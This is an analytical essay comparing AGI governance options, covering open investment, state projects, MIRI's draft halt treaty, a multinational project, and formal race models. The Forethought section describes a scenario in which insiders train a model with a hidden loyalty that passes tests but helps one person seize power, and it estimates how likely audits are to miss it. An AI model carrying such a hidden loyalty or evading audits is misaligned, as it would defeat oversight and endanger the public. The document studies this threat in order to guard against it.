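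The example counts only money. A government that feared American military domination might value winning at 1,000, and a dividend of 20 would make no difference. Bostrom agrees that shares are "certainly not enough" at present to make rivals abandon their own projects. He expects shares to reduce the urgency or scale of those projects only at the margin. Shares might do more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous, because a rival that already wanted to stop would then lose less by stopping.

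Wide ownership would also affect who had influence after AGI arrived. A project owned by the US government would give a share only to Americans, who make up about 4.2% of the world's population. Bostrom compares this with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He gets 0.96 for the American state project, even on the generous assumption that all Americans would have equal influence, and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. The difference is small, and shareholders do not always decide how their shares are voted. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500.

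### How a state project could lead to a seizure of power

*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary of the debate, rates a state project slightly better than Bostrom's model on enforcing safety standards but far worse on concentration of power. The ratings mix Bostrom's opinions with Algon's own. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a fuller argument about power in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which considers what would change if all Western AGI development took place in one project.

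At present, OpenAI's engineers can test the models that Anthropic sells, and each company benefits from exposing the other's faults. If the government closed the other laboratories or merged them into one project, far fewer people outside that project would understand its systems well enough to notice wrongdoing, and no competitor would benefit from reporting it.

A government project with a monopoly would have little reason to share its best systems, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products or lose customers. The project could keep a system far more capable than anything available to legislators, judges or journalists. A lawyer challenging an illegal order, for example, would then have weaker AI than the officials who gave it.

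A small group inside the project could also train a model with a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served one person when he asked it to seize power. Other parts of the government would then install copies of the model without knowing this. If each independent team that examined the model had a 30% chance of discovering the loyalty, five teams would all miss it only about 17% of the time, compared with 70% for one team. This calculation probably overstates how much rival companies would help, because they could test only the models that a competitor released, not those it kept for itself.

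In the last step, the project merges with the rest of the state. A president has limited time, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely he can work with each one. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and neither the project nor the government would be independent enough to restrain the other. If the army and police had come to rely on the project's AI to run drones, communications and intelligence, whoever controlled that AI could use them without the consent of most soldiers and officers.

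Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in more detail in a 2025 Forethought report, *AI-Enabled Coups*. They point out that a head of state could openly replace officials, who owe their loyalty to the law, with AI systems that obey him personally. Their proposed protections include inspections of AI systems for hidden loyalties and rules that forbid the systems to assist a coup.

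Forethought's 2024 note compares one project with several, regardless of who owns them. A single licensed company would therefore have some of the same weaknesses as a state project.

| Obstacle to a seizure of power | State project | One licensed company | Several companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rivals able to expose wrongdoing | None | None | Several |
| Reason to sell the best systems | Weak | Moderate, because sales bring income | Strong, because rivals sell theirs |
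| Independence from army and police | Low | Depends on contracts and inspectors | Higher, since the state deals with several firms |
| Who could take control of the project away | Courts and legislators, if officials obey them | The government | The government |

The licensed monopoly in Bostrom's reply to the monopoly argument would give the leading project time for safety work, but it would also remove the domestic competitors that make a seizure of power harder. It would still keep the project's owners separate from the government, as long as the two did not work together too closely.

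### How certain Forethought is

The 2024 note, which is labelled as rough research, concludes that centralizing AGI development is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but describes this judgement as very uncertain. The note states with more confidence that nobody should feel sure that centralization would be good.

Their conclusion depends partly on how likely they think misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. They put the chance below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Suppose a single project would reduce this risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If the original risk is 10%, the project removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, which makes the world less safe. If the original risk is 50%, it removes 10 points and adds 3, which makes the world safer. So two people who agree about how a coup might happen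 could still disagree about whether to centralize, because they estimate the risk of misalignment differently.

Forethought lists several other ways it could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could protect its models from theft, or governments might be unable to restrain competing companies through regulation. Someone might also design reliable checks on a central project, but Forethought had not seen a convincing design, and it asks what would stop a project from ignoring the checks once it became very powerful. It also doubts that centralization would ease the race with China, though it accepts that it might.

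They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one version they find promising, a central project would do only the basic training and safety testing. It would have to share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Another version would keep several companies but require a central body's approval before any of them trained a much more capable model.

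### Could a company seize power?

A company could also use superintelligence to take control of a country or the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen if AI improved so quickly that the first project to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, and concludes that a private company is the developer least likely to do so. The company's government starts with far more military force, can monitor the company, and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. No domestic authority can do the same to a government project, although other countries could threaten war or withhold parts it needs to make chips.

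This advantage lasts only as long as the government is stronger and knows what is happening. A company that hid a sudden advance for a few months might by then be able to disable the forces sent against it, so monitoring matters more than military strength. A company might also win a president's support and seize power with him, leaving nobody to take the company over.

Forethought's 2026 note also gives an argument for a government project. Nobody designed company boards to govern political power, and nobody has tested whether they can. If AGI followed the company's instructions and the company followed its chief executive, he could deceive the board or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would have enormous power over everyone else. Democratic government is the best method people have tried for controlling political power. Forethought adds that a government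 would probably take over a successful private project anyway, and might do so in haste and without involving its allies.

For these reasons, the 2026 note concludes that the possibility of a project becoming a world government strengthens the case for government leadership, preferably by several democracies together. Forethought holds this view weakly and does not claim that it outweighs everything else. Together, the two notes suggest that a company is easier to stop before it gains decisive power, but that it may be better for a democratic government than a company to hold that power. Bostrom's model appeals more to people who think there will be time to intervene.

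### Adam Thierer's argument from competition

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes almost any government ownership of AI. He published *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies and senior officials had discussed federal stakes with the industry. Thierer distinguishes "hard" nationalization, or outright ownership, from "soft" forms such as shareholdings and profit-sharing. He rejects both because they assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

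Thierer sees the market as a way to discover what works. Firms try different ideas, customers choose among them, and failures make room for something better. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He expects this to slow innovation and make the country less competitive, and he thinks government control of communications technology also endangers free speech. He would address problems caused by AI with taxes and regulations that apply generally.

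People who want AI to advance more slowly may count slower innovation as an advantage, so Thierer's argument is more relevant to existential risk if it also applies to safety research. Nobody yet knows which alignment methods will work on a superintelligence, and several laboratories trying different methods might find a good one that a single project would have dismissed. But competition rewards safety research only if buyers or regulators can tell which systems are safer, and a company that rushes may gain customers before anyone notices the difference. Thierer's concern about speech is also relevant, because a government that owned the AI people used for news and advice could more easily hide an attempted seizure of power.

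Thierer and Bostrom agree about nationalization but disagree about public shareholdings. Bostrom would welcome share purchases by governments and their investment funds, because these would spread the benefits and give more states a reason to protect the company. Thierer would see a US government stake as a soft form of the control he opposes.

### Shareholders, promises and the option to stop

Bostrom's critics point out that AGI Corp would still belong to investors who want profits. One argued in the LessWrong discussion that a company with duties to its shareholders would choose speed over safety even with a partial monopoly, because it would still have foreign rivals. Bostrom writes that American directors already have considerable freedom to consider things other than immediate profit, and that a public-benefit charter would give them more. He adds that shareholders would care about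 more than dividends, because AGI could change their lives in other ways.

Wide ownership could strengthen that reply. The invented developer's owners would accept up to 10% of added risk. If they included a tenth of the world's people, they would bear ten times as much of the loss and would accept only 1%. But this works only if directors consider their shareholders' survival as well as their wealth. Most small investors never vote their shares, and the fund managers who vote on their behalf usually concentrate on financial returns.

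Another commenter worried about executives who use a company for their own purposes. Bostrom replied that officials and heads of charities also use their organizations this way, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. He suspected academic research would not settle the matter, which might depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to lead AI companies, compared with those likely to run a government project.

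The promise not to expropriate investors is harder to defend. A commenter wrote that Trump had left the US government unable to make any credible guarantee, so foreign governments would not take part. Bostrom called this an overstatement. He said that foreigners still wanted American assets, and that the interest rate on 30-year government bonds, which would be high if lenders expected the United States to default, was not especially high by historical standards. He thinks investors may still trust American property law even if they have lost confidence in other American commitments.

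The bond market is weak evidence that Washington would let Chinese shareholders keep their votes in a company with a decisive military technology. Lenders can expect repayment and still doubt this promise, which is the one that matters most. In 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of reserves belonging to Russia's central bank. The American government can already block foreign purchases of sensitive companies, and Bostrom acknowledges that investors from rival countries might need special permission. The War Department's threat to use emergency powers against Anthropic also gives investors a reason to worry. Commenters raised similar doubts about a company based in China, where property rights are weaker. Bostrom replied that this made his model less likely there, but no less desirable if it happened.

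Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, objects that the model would give huge fortunes to founders and early investors who, in his view, have made the world more dangerous. He turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to contribute to existential risk. Bostrom prefers not to confiscate money from people who followed the existing rules, but he would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as they did not approach 100%. Such a tax might satisfy a concern about fairness, but it would hardly discourage the next founder, who would still keep most of a vast fortune.

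A temporary arrangement might also become permanent. If AGI Corp became the most powerful organization in the world, its owners could resist any later reform that reduced their influence. Bostrom hopes that by then people will better understand what kind of government they need, and that superintelligent advisers will help them. He does not explain why the owners would agree to give up power.

People who want to stop all AI development have a more basic objection. A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt, disputed Bostrom's claim that every governance model leaves open the danger of an AI taking over on its own, arguing that an international agreement not to build superintelligence would address that danger directly. Bostrom replied to another commenter that his paper compares ways of developing AGI and does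 not ask whether anyone should develop it. He agreed that his model is probably the wrong one if all development should stop. He thinks developers are more likely to align AI than governments are to shut it down, but he says he does not have "a very high level of conviction" in the model and could come to prefer another.

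## The case for an agreement between governments instead of a national project

A worldwide ban on building superintelligence would stop both state and commercial projects. People who favor a ban want governments to regulate AI and join a treaty, but not to build superintelligence themselves. They argue that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, so a government that built one would run the same risk of misalignment as a company. A government project might also frighten other governments into racing, or even into war.

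### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a possible version of such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft has 15 articles with a commentary, and the team describes many of its numbers as guesses that need further study.

The United States and China would lead the agreement because most frontier AI development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up, so other countries would have to join. Members would normally deny AI chips to non-members, which would give those countries a reason to join. The United States and China would form an Executive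 Council that acts only by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of its technical staff.

The central limits apply to training runs, measured by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
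- The agreement would ban any run above 10²⁴.
- For models that already existed, it would ban further training above 10²³.

This ceiling is low enough that the makers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, could not lawfully repeat the run. The bill before the US Congress starts with a threshold ten times higher. People could keep using existing models, including some trained with far more computing power than the agreement would allow for a new one.

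Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) would have to move it to a monitored facility within 120 days, but would keep ownership. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so it would be impractical to break the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward, which looks feasible because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print them. Inspectors would also have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips, so slow cables would prevent training while still letting the chips run existing models.

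Limits on computing power would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an unmonitored training run of 10²² operations would match one of 10²⁴ today in a little over four years. The draft would therefore restrict research on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the restricted research and track their employment. This is conceivable because the leading companies have only about 5,000 such researchers, but a few people trying a new approach on ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

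Members would normally respond to a violation with sanctions or visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the data centers, even in a country outside the agreement. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but it would have to approve a surprise inspection beforehand, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. A government that suspected its main rival might then find it easier to justify an attack than to get an inspection. The draft partly makes up for this by encouraging both powers to use their own intelligence services and forbidding members to hide AI work from satellites and other remote monitoring.

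The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. They think meeting these conditions, which appear in their discussion and not in the agreement's articles, could take decades. A country could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

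### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against people like Aschenbrenner by borrowing their assumptions. They do not claim that the assumptions are true, only that anyone who holds them should oppose a race. There are two premises:

- Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons.
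- Governments understand this, act rationally, and put their own survival first.

From these they derive dangers at each stage of a race:

- A government that saw its rival approaching superintelligence would have reason to attack the project or steal its results.
- If the winner lost control of its system, it would face something stronger than any army. It would also be more likely to lose control, because only a very rapid leap in ability would leave rivals no time to respond, and such a leap would leave little time to develop safeguards.
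- If the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

They conclude that each government should prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and should race only if it expects its rival to race.

The danger of attack undermines a major argument for a state project, that a monopoly could use a long lead to work on safety. A long American lead would give China a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centers would be hard to hide. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

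Game theorists call the resulting situation a trust dilemma. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. On average, it gets 10*q* by holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, by racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even quite unreliable verification might be enough. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, by contrast, a state did better by racing alone than by mutual restraint, and only fear of retaliation kept the two states from racing.

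### Where a defender of racing would disagree

The result depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone. If that gain were 9 instead of the example's 2, a state would hold back only if it were at least 50% sure that its rival would too. If the gain were more than 10, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Defenders of racing can argue for a higher number in several ways.

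The easiest objection to Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing is that misalignment is unlikely. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They show that a superintelligence powerful enough to give a decisive advantage would be riskier than a less powerful one, but this could be true whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and dreads Chinese domination could accept their reasoning about severity and still want to race.

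A defender of a national project could also doubt that rivals would attack. The United States did not bomb the Soviet nuclear program in the 1940s, even when it had the only atomic bombs. Leaders may be unwilling to start a war over an advantage that is still uncertain. Katzke and Futerman reply that a limited strike or a cyberattack might seem worth the risk, and cite a war game about an AI race in which the trailing states regularly attacked. War games are weak evidence, since the players don't face the consequences of a real attack.

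Perhaps the leading country could pull ahead gradually, so that no single advance seemed worth a war. Rivals would then have time to see the outcome coming and intervene or catch up, but they would have to act on a forecast, which governments often fail to do.

Some leaders also want dominance more than security, and would value winning more than the second premise allows. But this objection weakens the usual case for an American project, which presents the project as self-defense. If leaders on both sides want dominance, a treaty is harder to keep, but the winner is also less likely to keep a promise to use its power well.

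Katzke and Futerman themselves give a case in which racing makes sense. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore decides to build, and an agreement would change that decision only by bringing the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

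They are optimistic that inspectors could do this, because a superintelligence project would need conspicuous data centers and would be distinct from most civilian AI. But civilian and dangerous AI work are harder to separate than airliners and missiles, because the companies that sell AI to the public are also trying to build superintelligence. They also expect fear of war to make formal enforcement largely unnecessary. Scher and colleagues rely more on the threat of force, and they state it openly in their draft because they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one.

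### A national project compared with a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four possible futures on four dangers in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both belong to the MIRI team and later helped write the draft agreement, so their ratings are not independent support for it. In the "light touch" future, private companies develop AI with little regulation, much as they do today. In the "threat of sabotage" future, states keep one another's AI weak by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. The danger called "lock-in" is a lasting and harmful order, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

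| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project does better than a light-touch approach only on misuse, because one guarded project can keep dangerous models away from terrorists. It does no better on loss of control, because it would still be racing, now against another state. It does worse on war and lock-in because it aims for American control over AI development everywhere.

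Barnett and Scher think a national project could succeed only if it kept its lead, avoided sabotage and war, stopped the technology from spreading, controlled AI systems that were improving themselves, and turned the result into stable control over other countries. Even a competent government would find it hard to meet all five conditions. To illustrate, if each had an independent 80% chance, the chance of meeting them all would be about 33%. Meeting the last one would also leave one government dominant over the rest of the world, which is close to the lock-in Barnett and Scher fear.

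The table's ratings are judgements rather than calculations. The "low" ratings assume that governments have already established a halt, and the difficulty of establishing one is listed separately as a drawback. A government choosing a policy today would also have to consider the chance that negotiations fail or that a halt collapses after a few years. The table has no row for companies under strict licensing, so it does not show that a halt is better than the kind of public regulation Bostrom describes.

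Their immediate recommendation, more modest than a halt, is for governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools to stop dangerous AI work worldwide if they later decide to. Governments that disagree about the risk of misalignment could still want this, because the same tools would help against misuse, including by terrorists.

### A joint project by several democracies

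Governments could also agree to build superintelligence together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares a project run by the United States and other democracies with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of the joint project | Disadvantages of the joint project |
|---|---|---|
| US-only project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; perhaps a longer lead | More bureaucracy; more places for secrets to leak |
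| Private companies under regulation | More likely to have a monopoly, so more time for safety; perhaps better security | Concentrates power; less innovation |
| UN-led project | Easier to achieve; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; less risk of deadlock | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

MacAskill tentatively prefers the joint project. He bases it on Intelsat, the international satellite organization. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries essential for making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

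Technical measures would make it harder for the United States to take over the project. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut down the data centers. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures guard against a seizure of power more directly than anything in Aschenbrenner's plan.

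The project would speed up AI at first. MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it gets far enough ahead to stop and start development when it chooses. He accepts that AGI would arrive earlier as a result. Members would need permission to train their own models above 10²⁷ operations, a threshold a thousand times higher than MIRI's ceiling.

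To China, a project with an American majority and eight American allies would look much like an American one, so the danger of attack that Katzke and Futerman describe would remain. MacAskill tries to reduce that danger by inviting China to join as an ordinary member. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. If China chose this option, it would have to trust that promise when it could no longer compete.

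MacAskill says many of his specific proposals are surely wrong. He mainly worries that the arrangement would be very unusual, that its bureaucracy might make bad decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He thinks governments are more likely to form such a project if American leaders expect a sudden leap to superintelligence, but he thinks those leaders will more likely see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case they would have less reason to give other countries a say.

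### How a halt could fail

A halt may be impossible to negotiate. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to one. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI, but a dialogue does not limit training runs. The MIRI team sketches a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and research on verification. The governments would then exchange confidential lists of their data centers and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The early steps would be useful even if the governments never agreed on limits. But chips would keep spreading in the meantime, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

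A ban could also push the work into secret laboratories, where outside researchers could not examine it and the staff might be the people least worried about the risk. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with 10,000 H100s, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000. At the speeds the draft assumes, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days but would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷. A cheat could therefore break the limit easily, but would need many more chips or much better algorithms to carry out a very large training run in secret. That makes the ban on research the most important part of the agreement and also the hardest to verify.

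The opposite failure is a halt that never ends. Amendments to the MIRI draft need the Council's consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place after the other thought them unnecessary. Experts might also never agree that alignment methods would work on a system nobody has built. If superintelligence could be made safe and would greatly improve human life, a permanent ban would come close to an existential catastrophe, because it would be a lasting loss of humanity's prospects. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years, but it could not lift the ban without the Council.

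Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even a temporary delay has a downside. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without great advances in medicine. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn more about safety once they have the system to study. He warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

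A badly designed or badly timed pause could increase the risk. If it binds only careful developers, careless ones will take the lead. If it limits training runs but not research, algorithms will keep improving. At a threefold improvement each year, a training run after four years would be as effective as one 81 times its size at the start of the pause, and developers would face that jump all at once when the pause ended. The MIRI draft restricts research partly for this reason. Governments that pause too early, when there is little to learn, may also be unwilling to pause again when it matters.

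Bostrom's calculation counts only people already alive. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues object to stopping late because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one.

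A brief pause just before superintelligence would also come when every developer had the most to gain from continuing. Bostrom's preferred timing therefore works only if a single developer has a secure lead or governments can already make every developer stop. The off switch that Barnett and Scher want would also serve his plan, provided governments built it before they needed it.

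## Whether a government monopoly would slow the race

AI developers in a race have a reason to spend less time on safety because each wants to be first. A government that closed all but one laboratory would end the race within its own country. Two formal models help estimate how much danger that would remove and whether the remaining laboratory's owner would then choose to slow down.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

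*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster.

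Two other numbers affect how many precautions the teams drop. The first is enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The second is the maximum possible skill. If this is 2, the gap between the least and most skilled possible teams matters twice as much in the race as dropping every precaution.

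Suppose there are five teams, enmity is 1, maximum skill is 2, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But the cut does harm only if that team wins, which happens one time in five. The gain and the harm balance when every team chooses a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With ten teams, each wins only one time in ten, so teams have less reason to be safe and the risk rises to 80%.

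The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster for the same enmity and maximum skill:

| Number of teams | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowledge of the teams' skill makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own skill takes less care when that skill is low. When every team's skill is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. Its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that wins with a narrow lead will have taken little care.

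Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a larger field makes it less likely that an unskilled, careless team will win. With enmity at 0.5 and maximum skill at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still consider merging teams the most helpful way to change their number, since splitting teams would help only in special cases.

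A single team would have no reason to cut corners, so the risk would fall to zero if going slowly were enough to make an AI completely safe. But if nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, a lone team could take every known precaution and still fail.

A government monopoly would also leave developers in other countries free to continue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programs could pay for a frontier training run today, so state monopolies might realistically leave two teams, one American and one Chinese.

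Two hostile states could be about as dangerous as five companies that are less hostile to each other. In a model where every team knows everyone's skill and maximum skill is 2, two states with an enmity of 1 have a 42% risk of disaster. Five companies have a 45% risk with an enmity of 0.5 and a 39% risk with an enmity of 0.4. Nobody has measured enmity between real developers, but it may be higher between states, because a company that loses to a competitor can usually keep selling something, while a government might fear for its survival.

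### Firms that can respond to each other

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and cannot react to what others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms that can change speed at any moment would pace themselves, meaning they deliberately slow AI capability growth so that safety work can keep up.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety, which stands for the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate *g* that is slower than a racing firm. While the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

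In one example, the effect of a firm's own capability on its profit is *a* = 0.30, the effect of its rival's capability is *b* = 0.20, safety advances at *g* = 0.5, and firms discount future profits at 15% a year. The hazard, or yearly rate of disaster, is a constant *h* whenever capability is above safety. The firms start level with each other and at the safety boundary.

- If both pace at 0.5, there is no danger and profits grow by 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20), or 5% a year. Each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times its current yearly profit.
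- If both race, profits grow by 10% a year until a disaster ends them. Each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *h*), or 1/(0.05 + *h*), times its current yearly profit.

| Hazard *h* | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of racing (pacing is worth 10) | What two firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 14.3 | Race |
| 0.05 | 39% | 10 | Race or pace |
| 0.10 | 63% | 6.7 | Race or pace |
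| 0.20 | 86% | 4 | Pace |

The firms' behavior changes at hazards of 0.05 and 0.15. Slowing from full speed to half speed costs a firm 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.15, of its yearly profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm gets back 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.10, so a joint slowdown costs it 0.05.

When the hazard is below 0.05, each firm loses less from the danger than it would from a joint slowdown. Each firm can get at least the value of racing whatever the other does, so a promise to slow down would not last. Both firms race even though a hazard of 0.02 gives them an 18% chance of disaster within ten years.

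Between 0.05 and 0.15, slowing down benefits a firm only if the other firm slows down too. Racing and pacing are then both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. Which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would prefer not to.

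Above 0.15, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Pacing is an equilibrium in this range.

### What a single owner would do

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is about separate firms, but its payoffs suggest how a monopoly might behave. Suppose one owner controls both firms, cares only about profit, and keeps them level. At a hazard of 0.10, pacing is worth 10 and racing is worth 6.7, so the owner can choose pacing without having to trust a competitor. But at a hazard of 0.02, racing is worth 14.3, more than pacing, so the owner races, as the two separate firms would. Above a hazard of 0.15, separate firms can pace without a monopoly.

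So removing competition and caring about the public's losses are separate advantages. The monopoly prevents a race that the owners themselves would regret, but not one that is profitable for them and terrible for everyone else.

A government could prevent the profitable race too, but only if it counted the public's losses. At a hazard of 0.02, racing earns the owner an extra 4.3 years' worth of current profit. If the owner also counted the public's loss from a disaster, discounted at the same 15% a year, it would prefer pacing once that loss exceeded about 36 years' worth of profit. For two firms that together earned $100 billion a year, the threshold is about $3.6 trillion, far less than an existential catastrophe would cost. Even a government that counted only a small part of the public's loss would pace, unless it put a high value on a military lead.

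A law that made private owners pay for the risk they created could have a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh leave losses to the public out of their calculations, but they note that firms would pace their development more readily if they took any of those losses into account. The law would have to charge for the risk in advance or forbid it, because lawsuits would come too late.

A government could also make racing less attractive by speeding up safety research. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing would become sustainable at a hazard of 0.02 instead of 0.05, and perpetual racing would stop being an equilibrium above 0.06 instead of 0.15. At a hazard of 0.10, two private firms would then pace without any agreement. This assumes that money can speed up alignment research, which is less certain than its ability to speed up data center construction.

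Defenders of state projects also say that governments can be patient because they depend less on sales. In the example, patience doesn't affect whether firms pace, because the hazard stays the same however far AI gets ahead of safety. If the hazard grows as AI gets further ahead, patience does help, because a patient owner cares more about the greater danger later in the race.

The result also depends on how far AI is ahead of safety when the owner takes over. Existing models remain dangerous during a pause, and the owner earns no growth from them while safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.10, a profit-seeking owner in the example would wait up to about 3.2 years, but would rather race if safety needed longer. A monopoly created late might therefore keep racing where one created earlier would have slowed down.

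### When firms can hide their progress

Companies develop and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to firms that can see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm can then race in secret and build an insurmountable lead before its rival notices.

In the worked example, pacing can withstand a longer delay in detecting firms' progress when the danger is greater. At a hazard of 0.06, pacing can last if firms can hide their progress for no more than about a year. At 0.10, the limit is nearly six years. Below 0.05, pacing fails however open the firms are, and above 0.15 it can last whatever the delay. So inspectors who reveal internal progress help most when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

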